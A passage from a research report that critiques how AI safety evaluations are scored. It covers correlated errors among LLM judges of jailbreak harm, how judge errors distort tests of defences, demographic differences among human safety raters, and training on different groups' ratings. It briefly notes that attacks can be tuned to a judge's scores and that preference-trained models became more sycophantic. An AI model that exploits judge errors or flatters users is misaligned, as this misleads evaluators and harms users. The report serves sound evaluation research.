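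Some attacks are refined using a judge's scores, which gives them another way to exploit its errors. Souly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether StrongREJECT could be exploited this way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm did not consistently rise as attacks progressed. This is limited evidence of exploitation, because the sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which were already fairly harmful at the start of the attacks.

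### Why several judges can be wrong together

Researchers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Agreement is easy to find when most responses are plain refusals, as in the test of eight evaluators by Wan and colleagues, but it is less informative on difficult responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement with the formula

agreement = 1 + q·log₂ q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

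where q is the share of judges that flag a response. The value is 1 if all four judges agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels.

The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the cases that the other three all got wrong. It was 17% to 30%, compared with 51% to 59% on the balanced sample. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

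A shared tendency to flag too much could produce a drop of this size. Suppose four judges each flag 80% of both harmful and harmless responses, and their decisions are otherwise independent. On a sample that is half harmful and half harmless, each would be right 50% of the time. But when three of them are wrong, the response is almost certainly harmless, so the fourth would be right only 21% of the time. A majority vote among such judges would flag even more of the harmless responses than a single judge would.

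Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among LLM judges more generally. In their main group of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the researchers ignored the shared errors.

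Other tests found even less benefit from adding judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and majority votes were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the judges were independent. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

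Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that the judges share. But people may agree on the overall verdict for an example without agreeing on the reasons. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled harm. If a judge splits its decision into parts, there may therefore be no reliable human labels to check each part against.

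As another remedy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes testing models only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the original accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The gain may be smaller for judges that weren't used to choose the requests. A benchmark built this way would also leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

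### How judge errors distort tests of defences

Researchers test defences by measuring how often attacks succeed against them, so false alarms can make a defence look weaker than it is. With 10,000 responses per request, even a defence that blocked every harmful answer could still show the 63% failure rate calculated above for Best-of-N. A defence that makes a model answer with convincing nonsense could look just as bad, because a judge may score the nonsense as real help.

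Judges can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the defence changes a model's style without removing the harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes to harmful outputs raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points, even though the outputs remained just as harmful. For example, if 10% of a model's outputs are harmful and the judge catches 80% of them without flagging any harmless ones, the measured rate of harm is 8%. If a defence leaves the true rate at 10% but changes the model's writing so that the judge catches only 56% of harmful outputs, the measured rate drops to 5.6%. A paper could then report a 30% reduction in harm that had not happened.

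*A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that Circuit Breakers, a well-known defence, could make judging even harder because it trains models to answer unsafe requests with meaningless text. The paper did not test any defences. To measure the effect of such a defence, researchers would need human labels for both flagged and unflagged responses from the original and defended models.

Some developers of defences now use several judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-turn conversations, found that its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated and reported results from more than one judge.

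## Safety ratings from different groups of annotators

Researchers check classifiers and LLM judges against human labels, but a different pool of annotators may give different labels. In DICES, a dataset from Google researchers, large and varied pools of people rated the same chatbot conversations, so their ratings can be compared. Some groups rated conversations unsafe more often than other groups did, and in at least one case the majority verdict depended on the group. But people within each group also disagreed widely, and some raters contradicted their own earlier answers.

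### The DICES conversations and their raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws its material from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and at least 60 raters judged the chatbot's last reply. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
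|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Groups balanced | Country, gender | Race or ethnicity, age, gender |

Raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as endorsing a brand. A single yes made a rater's overall rating "unsafe". Of the 36,400 overall ratings in the smaller set, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

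This rule makes "unsafe" a broad category, since a rater who objects only to a political remark counts the same as one who sees incitement to violence. Mistakes also add up across the questions, as false alarms do across 25 continuations in toxicity tests. A rater with an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each of the 16 questions would call about 15% of harmless replies unsafe.

In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations, only the experts chose "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd did. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' therefore raised the share of conversations rated unsafe by 26 percentage points. Because these experts also write the guidelines for raters, their labels may be a better guide to company policy than to what the public considers harmful.

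### One conversation with two verdicts

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If an "unsafe" label requires more than half the votes, the Black raters would label the conversation unsafe and the White raters would not.

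The difference would also affect a study with a small panel. Three people drawn at random from the White raters would have a 29% chance of producing a majority for "unsafe", compared with 79% for three drawn from the Black raters.

The gap between the two groups is 34 points, with a standard error of about 14. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration from a set of 350. Even if the two groups had identical views, chance alone would produce a gap this unlikely in roughly seven of those conversations. A real difference is plausible here because of the history of racist violence against Black Americans, which Homan and colleagues suggest as the reason. But one example cannot show how often changing the raters would change the verdict.

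### Average differences between groups

To estimate average differences, Homan and colleagues combined both sets, which gave them about 101,000 overall ratings from 252 people. A plain comparison of averages could mislead, because some raters saw more harmful conversations than others and each person rated hundreds. They therefore used a multilevel model, which estimates several influences at once:

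score = α + rater + conversation + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

The rater term represents how strict a rater is, and the conversation term represents how harmful people find a conversation. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise. A higher score makes an "unsafe" rating more likely. The table shows estimates from the model without interactions between groups. A ratio above 1 means more unsafe ratings, and each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

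| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous and White raters | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine and White raters | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black and White raters | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian and White raters | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women and men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend from younger to older raters | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

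These figures are better for comparing effects than for calculating exact odds, because a probit model does not produce true odds ratios. South Asian and Indigenous raters were clearly stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were more lenient. Black raters were only slightly stricter on average, despite the large gap on the lynching conversation. Older raters gave fewer unsafe ratings than younger raters. The paper states the reverse in one passage, but its estimates and discussion both support this finding.

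Homan and colleagues conclude that race has little effect on its own and matters mainly in combination with other characteristics. They base this on a second model that includes interactions between characteristics, where the figure for each race applies only to a reference group, such as men with a college degree. However, the table above shows sizeable average differences for some groups.

The evidence for particular combinations of demographic traits is mixed. Among White raters, women gave somewhat more unsafe ratings than men, but among East Asian raters they gave fewer (interaction ratio 0.47, interval 0.23 to 0.93). The paper describes South Asian women as especially strict, but the interval for their interaction ratio (1.56, interval 0.87 to 2.83) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate for Indigenous raters without education beyond high school is 3.12 (interval 0.79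 to 15.71), but only ten Indigenous people took part, so a few individuals could account for this estimate.

Groups also differed in how strongly they reacted to more severe harm, which affects the measured size of an improvement. The model's estimated probability that Indigenous women would rate a conversation "unsafe" was 20% for conversations that experts considered benign and 53% for those they considered extreme. That is a difference of 33 points, compared with 11 points for White women. If an update to a chatbot turned replies like the extreme ones into replies like the benign ones, both groups would report less harm, but the reduction would be three times as large when Indigenous women did the rating.

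### Agreement within and between groups

A group could be unusually strict without its members agreeing on which conversations are unsafe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured this agreement in DICES-350. They divided Krippendorff's alpha within each group by a similar statistic for pairs of one member and one outsider. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

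| Group (number of raters) | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women (16) | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To test whether chance could explain these ratios, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the figures. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. The ratios for all five groups in the table were significant, but only the one for White men remained so after correcting for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall, so a pool of White men would report less harm than the mixed pool did.

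Agreement was low in every group, reaching only 0.24 even among Latine women, the most consistent group. The raters of Wikipedia comments described earlier reached 0.45 on a simpler question. Raters recruited from only one group would therefore still not have shared a single standard of safety.

A larger international dataset, D3, shows a similar pattern. Its 4,309 annotators, from 21 countries, rated the offensiveness of 4,554 social media posts, with about 24 ratings per post. Prabhakaran and colleagues found significantly more agreement within regions than across them for six of the eight regions. The difference remained significant for three regions after the correction. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement, at 1.36. But agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, so people from the same region often disagreed too.

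### Beliefs, identity and the type of text

Raters' beliefs can predict their labels better than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the US rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. For posts with racist content about Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings of offensiveness. The correlation was −0.51, so racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in raters' averages. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59. That gap accounts for about 1% of the variation, partly because only 13% of the raters were Black.

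A second study was closer to how researchers build toxicity datasets, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six ratings per post. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive. The association was weaker, but Sap and colleagues measured each attitude with a single question this time, which is less precise. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts also better matched the ratings of people who scored higher on racist beliefs.

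Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which 17,280 people in the US each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. Holding other characteristics equal, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If 40% of other raters considered a comment toxic, this ratio would imply that 52% of LGBTQ+ raters did, enough to change the majority verdict. There was at least some disagreement about 85% of the comments, but Kumar and colleagues had deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to disagree about.

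*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) came closest to replacing one pool of raters with another. It gave the same comments to separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who belonged to neither group. Many of the comments mentioned these groups. Raters' identity was a statistically significant factor in identity-related labels. Before labelling, all raters had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions correctly, and they received explanations of their mistakes. This may have brought their standards closer together, although Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening.

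A difference between annotator groups in one dataset may not carry over to another. In the study by Sap and colleagues, women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. But Goyal and colleagues point out that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men in the Wikipedia data collected by Wulczyn and colleagues.

### How a change of pool can reverse a comparison

If a pool of annotators is stricter about every kind of harm by the same proportion, every system's harm rate rises but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the pool is stricter about one kind of harm and more lenient about another. For example, Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were less likely to consider anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to object to vulgar language and to posts in African-American English.

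DICES does not divide its conversations by system, so it cannot show such a reversal directly. In an invented example, two chatbots each write 1,000 replies, and no reply contains both kinds of language.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with swear words | 100 | 40 |
| Replies with anti-Black content | 50 | 90 |
| Unsafe according to pool 1, which flags 60% of both | 90 | 78 |
| Unsafe according to pool 2, which flags 30% of swearing and 90% of anti-Black content | 75 | 93 |

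The first pool rates System B as safer, while the second rates System A as safer. The correction for evaluator errors described at the start of the report would not resolve this disagreement, because it needs reference labels and each pool would supply its own. Researchers would have to decide whose judgement the score should represent, or report results for each pool. They could avoid part of the problem by reporting swearing and racism separately.

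### How much demographic groups explain

Homan and colleagues' model explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings when it included only individual raters and conversations. Adding demographic characteristics and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Groups could still matter despite the small gain, because a model with a separate term for each rater already captures any difference between groups.

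A better test is whether the unexplained differences between individuals shrink when the model takes their groups into account, and they hardly did. On the scale used for the odds ratios above, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had a ratio of 2.33 in the model without demographics and 2.25 in the model with interactions. Differences between conversations were about as large, at 2.38. The comparison is rough, because the models with demographics probably left out the 44 people who did not state their race. Still, the effect of one standard deviation of individual strictness is larger than most of the group differences in the table, though not the one between South Asian and White raters.

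The paper also attributes 28% to 30% of the variation to the model's fixed effects. This figure overstates what demographics explain, because the fixed effects include the round of data collection as well as demographics, and the last round contained more harmful conversations.

Some of the individual variation comes from people answering the same question differently at different times. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of the 990 conversations twice, four months apart. Of the 19 people who took part both times, eleven changed at least ten answers. One of those eleven changed 3,199, which is at least about 13% of the repeated answers, since no one could have answered more than 24,750 questions in each round. The other eight people changed fewer than ten answers. They may have been careful, but someone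 who marked everything as safe would be just as consistent.

For about a quarter of the 990 conversations, the votes for safe and unsafe were nearly tied, with 15 to 25 of about 40 raters on each side. If 22 people vote safe and 18 vote unsafe, a random three of them will have a majority for "unsafe" 42% of the time. Repeating the study with a small panel could therefore give a different verdict, even if the raters came from the same population.

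The platform used to recruit raters may matter as well as their country. On average, two US raters gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions, while two Indian raters differed on about two. The gap between the two recruitment platforms was nearly as large, although Aroyo and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. Researchers who recruit each country's raters through a different platform could mistake a difference between platforms for a cultural one.

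Inattention is harder to measure. The DICES researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) from the smaller set for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the Latine raters. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then checked the answers by hand. Such a rule could still exclude people who sincerely hold a minority view.

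No one has established how much of the remaining disagreement in DICES comes from unclear instructions. In the dataset paper, Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from rater errors, poor task design and low-quality conversations.

### Language models as substitutes for human raters

Recruiting large, varied pools of annotators is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) sorted user prompts from DICES into 14 types of harm and had a language model write more. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-7B) were then given each prompt with a demographic label, covering traits such as gender, age and ethnicity, and scored how unsafe the prompt was.

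No people took part, and Naseem and colleagues did not compare the scores with the human ratings in DICES. They report a reliability of 0.87 for GPT-4o, but this figure compares the variation between types of harm with the variation within them. It shows that GPT-4o's scores depended mostly on the type of harm, but it doesn't measure whether they matched anyone's judgement.

All three models gave higher risk scores with the age label "40+" than with "18–25" (0.46 against 0.36 for GPT-4o), whereas older people in DICES gave fewer unsafe ratings than younger people. The comparison is imperfect because the models scored the users' prompts, while the people rated the chatbot's replies. The models were also instructed to consider a "demographic context", not to answer as a member of the group.

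Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. It measures demographic sensitivity as the variance of the group averages and reports 0.119 for GPT-4o. But the group averages it lists are all within 0.06 of the overall mean, so their variance should be no more than 0.0036. The dataset's 43,050 samples also match the number of rows in DICES-350, which has one row for each of 123 raters on each of 350 conversations, so the dataset may contain far fewer than 43,050 different prompts.

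Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, did check language models against people. They had 45 models predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including DICES. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, uniform))

where D is the share of answers that would have to move to make two distributions equal, and "uniform" means an equal share for every option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than equal shares scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. For example, if people answered 60% safe, 30% unsafe and 10% unsure, a prediction of 76%, 20% and 4% would score 40.

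Predictions were worse for specific groups than for the general population, by 1 to 5 points for the five leading models. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at about 10 points, and was only 1 to 2 points for groups defined by age or gender. This test used opinion surveys, not DICES. Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the loss may be smaller on other questions.

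The training that turns a language model into an assistant improved predictions when people mostly agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Language models would therefore be least reliable for conversations like those in DICES that split raters almost evenly. Larger models did better, so newer ones may score higher than those tested in 2025. Researchers could test this by having a model predict how each group in DICES voted, although a model trained on the public ratings would have an unfair advantage.

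## Models trained on the ratings of different social groups

Raters can affect a model's harm score by supplying the ratings that train it and by grading its output. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied whose ratings trained the model. Models trained on women's ratings scored slightly lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, but how the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a much bigger difference. One LLM judge graded every model, so the study cannot show whether women and men would have seen the same improvement. A few studies of toxicity classifiers have varied both the training group and the grading group, and found little sign that a classifier trained on a group's own labels serves that group best.

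### How people rated the responses

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They took prompts about gender from existing red-teaming and bias datasets and generated responses with an open model that had no safety training. For some responses, they told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five of the 1,761 pairs of prompt and response for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

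The paper reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% comes from an odds ratio of 0.821, not a difference in average scores. At that ratio, if 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of men would agree. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between conservative and liberal participants or between Black and White participants, but conservative and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware.

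The gender gap is about the same size as the one in DICES. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of generated images, also found that women flagged more harm than men, including most of what men flagged. The gap is reversed in the Wikipedia ratings mentioned earlier, so its direction seems to depend on the material or on who the raters are.

Participants disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts any difference on the five-point scale. If three people all considered a response toxic, and each was equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", their ratings would still differ 75% of the time. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often people disagreed on whether a response was toxic at all.

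### The effect of the training group

The researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It minimises

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

where s is the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become since training began, and σ again gives a probability.

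OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Averaged over the seven models, toxicity was 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Average emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

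The toxicity gap must have arisen because men and women ordered some responses differently, or because their ratings produced different numbers of ties or errors. Men's more lenient ratings do not explain the gap by themselves, because DPO uses only the order of two responses. If men had rated every response less toxic than women did by the same small amount, the training pairs would have been the same.

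Chance is also harder to rule out than the reported p-value of 0.002 suggests, because all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings. Their agreement shows that the gap does not depend on one model, but the gap could still come from the particular women and men who took part, or from the particular responses they saw. This problem is worse for the comparison by ethnicity. Only 138 participants were Black, so they gave at most 690 ratings for each dimension, and the researchers limited the White group to the same number.

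One check would be to split the participants into two groups at random, train a model on each group's ratings and measure the gap between the models' scores. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) uses a similar control for toxicity classifiers, comparing models based on real demographic groups with models based on random ones. Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

### The effect of combining ratings

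Each response had about three raters, so the researchers also tested five rules for handling disagreements in the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each rule lowered the toxicity score compared with the untrained models. The label counts are estimates from the study's totals, because the paper does not report the size of each training set.

| Rule | Fall in toxicity | Labels left (estimate) |
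|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 | 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The difference between these two rules, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

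The poor result for unanimous responses could be due largely to a lack of data, since this rule leaves fewer examples, according to the supplement. It may leave even fewer than the table suggests, because DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and both would have to be unanimous. If 15% of responses are unanimous and unanimity is independent between responses, only about 2% of the possible pairs remain. The researchers could have separated the effect of unanimity from that of having less data by training a model on an equally small random sample of the ratings, but they report no such test.

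The amount of data explains the other differences less convincingly. Averaging, majority voting and using one person's rating all leave one label per response, yet averaging lowered toxicity much more than the other two. The number of usable pairs could still differ, because DPO can't learn from two responses with the same label. Keeping every rating leaves about three times as many labels as averaging but did only slightly better, and the paper describes the two as comparable.

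Three raters choosing among five options often give three different answers. If they choose "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, and the rule picks one of the three answers at random, whereas the average uses all of them. This random tie-breaking may be why majority voting did about as well as using one person's rating.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that averaging several imprecise ratings reduces error. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement too. For example, three "neutral" ratings produce the same label as one "strongly disagree", one "neutral" and one "strongly agree".

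The number of points on the rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three categories, and 0.198 when they reduced them to two and dropped the neutral ratings. Coarser scales create more ties and so probably fewer training pairs. The participants used only the five-point scale, so the test measures the effect of discarding detail from their ratings, not how they would have answered a yes-or-no question.

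### One judge for every model

All of these results depend on GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two human experts checked its ratings on 50 randomly chosen responses, and their agreement with it averaged 85% across toxicity and emotional awareness. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower. The paper also does not say how close two toxicity scores had to be to count as agreement.

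This level of accuracy is probably enough to support the finding that training lowered toxicity by 0.242, but it is much weaker support for a gap of 0.035. If the judge scored responses from the men's models 0.035 too high on average, that error alone would produce the whole gap, and a check of 50 responses would be too small to reveal it.

The judge's scores may also reflect something broader than toxicity. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness had toxicity scores about 0.15 lower than the untrained models, which is about 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity ratings. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give kinder answers in general.

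Even an accurate judge would apply only one standard. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than models trained on White participants' ratings. GPT-4o-mini may apply a different standard of emotional awareness from the one Black participants used. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores for models trained on White, liberal and female participants' ratings as improvements, but did not ask the other groups whether they agreed.

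### What a full cross would show

To find out, researchers would need to train one model on women's ratings and another on men's, then have both women and men grade both models without knowing which was which. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented toxicity scores.

| Outcome | Graders | Model trained on women's ratings | Model trained on men's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the same model | Women | 0.20 | 0.24 |
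| | Men | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Each group prefers its own model | Women | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| | Men | 0.21 | 0.17 |

If women and men both preferred the model trained on women's ratings, developers could say that women's ratings had produced a less toxic model by either group's standard. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, this would be true only by women's standard, and a panel with equal numbers of women and men would find no difference. An LLM judge whose standards resembled women's would find the same gap of 0.04 in both cases, so the result from Ali and colleagues is compatible with either.

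Such an experiment would need many raters to detect an effect this small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, each group would have to give each model about 1,150 independent ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.035.

### Crosses with toxicity classifiers

Training on one group's labels and testing on another's is easier with classifiers, because researchers can divide existing labels by group. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, did this with Wikipedia comments that both women and men had rated for toxicity. They trained ten classifiers on women's labels, ten on men's and ten on a balanced mix, and tested each on women's, men's and mixed labels. The table shows the average true-positive rate.

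| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Changing which group's labels a classifier was trained on moved the rate by 0.01, while changing which group's labels it was tested on moved it by 0.04. Neither group's classifier had an advantage on its own group's labels. Both did worse on women's labels, perhaps because these were harder to predict. Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 against 0.49), and fewer women rated each comment, which makes their average less precise. The classifiers trained on both groups' labels had the highest true-positive rate on all three test sets.

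The classifiers that Binns and colleagues tested had a lower true-positive rate by women's standards, which means they missed more of the comments women considered toxic. Binns and colleagues describe the result as unfair to women because the classifiers raised more false alarms by those standards, but the paper reports similar rates for correctly clearing harmless comments.

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, found a similar pattern for judgements of fairness. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different social groups and asked whether a moderator should treat the two alike. A classifier trained on one group's answers usually predicted that group's answers no better than classifiers trained on other groups' answers did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group supplied the training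 data. The researchers deliberately chose contentious pairs, so their results may not apply to clearer cases.

Goyal and colleagues ran half of such a crossed comparison. They trained a classifier on the labels from each of their three rater pools, but tested all three classifiers on datasets that other people had labelled or built. The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.75 for raters in neither identity group and 0.71 for African American raters. On Civil Comments it did worst, at 0.87 compared with 0.90 and 0.91. The ranking of the pools therefore changed with the test set, but the test sets differed in their texts as well as their labellers, so either could explain the change. The pools' ratings of 25,500 comments are public, so other researchers could complete the comparison.

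These results cannot settle the question for chatbots, because a classifier predicts labels for existing texts, whereas a chatbot writes new texts that people have to rate. Group membership has had a clearer effect in choices between chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) simulated different samples of people choosing one model for everyone. When one group chose, people outside it tended to be less satisfied. In the US data, a sample of 100 White people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100, but worse for people who were not White.

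### Disagreement within each group

Testing a model trained on one group's ratings against another group's ratings could also miss much of the disagreement, because members of the same group often disagree, as they did in DICES. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 |
| Liberal | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
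| Men | 0.38 |
| White | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.33 |

With agreement this low, a model trained on "women's ratings" learns from conflicting judgements, some of them probably careless. The paper does not report agreement between groups, so it does not show whether women agreed with each other more than with men.

If groups are too coarse, developers could train a model for each individual instead. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models two years earlier. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, one had a prompt describing the participant, one was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and one was also trained to adapt to each participant's own ratings. People preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but they preferred the individually adapted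 model only marginally over the pooled one.

Unlike Ali and colleagues' study, this experiment brought back the people who supplied the training data to grade the models. Nobody graded a model adapted to someone else, so the experiment did not test every pairing of grader and model. It also measured preference instead of harm, and the two can differ. The models trained on ratings became more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward this in a short test even if it harms them in the long run.

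Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant and repeat the experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real participants, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated answers did. Researchers therefore could not rely on simulated women and men to fill in the missing half of the study by Ali and colleagues, where the gap to explain is only 0.035.

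## Evaluation methods that keep annotator disagreement

Annotators disagree about harm within groups as well as between them, yet most evaluations reduce their ratings to one label per text, usually by majority vote. An output that four raters in ten find harmful then counts as harmless, just like one that nobody objects to. Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep such disagreement in their data and scores. Its supporters have developed ways to score a classifier against individual raters, to predict how a chosen panel would vote, and to compare whole distributions of ratings. By these measures, toxicity classifiers agree with far fewer people than their published accuracy suggests. Which of two systems ranks higher can also depend on how a study combines the ratings.

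### The perspectivist proposal

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) describe a weak and a strong version of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect many ratings of each item but may still combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep every rating when they train or test a model. The simplest way is to include each text once per rating, so a comment that six people called toxic and four did not would appear ten times, six times labeled toxic and four times labeled non-toxic.

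One argument for keeping every rating is that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. Voting can also produce inconsistent labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that one sentence may be labelled as hate speech while another with similar content is not.

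*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting discards minority views in toxicity and safety labelling and typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Whether that perspective prevails in a given dataset depends on the annotator pool, because voting favours the view most common among the annotators.

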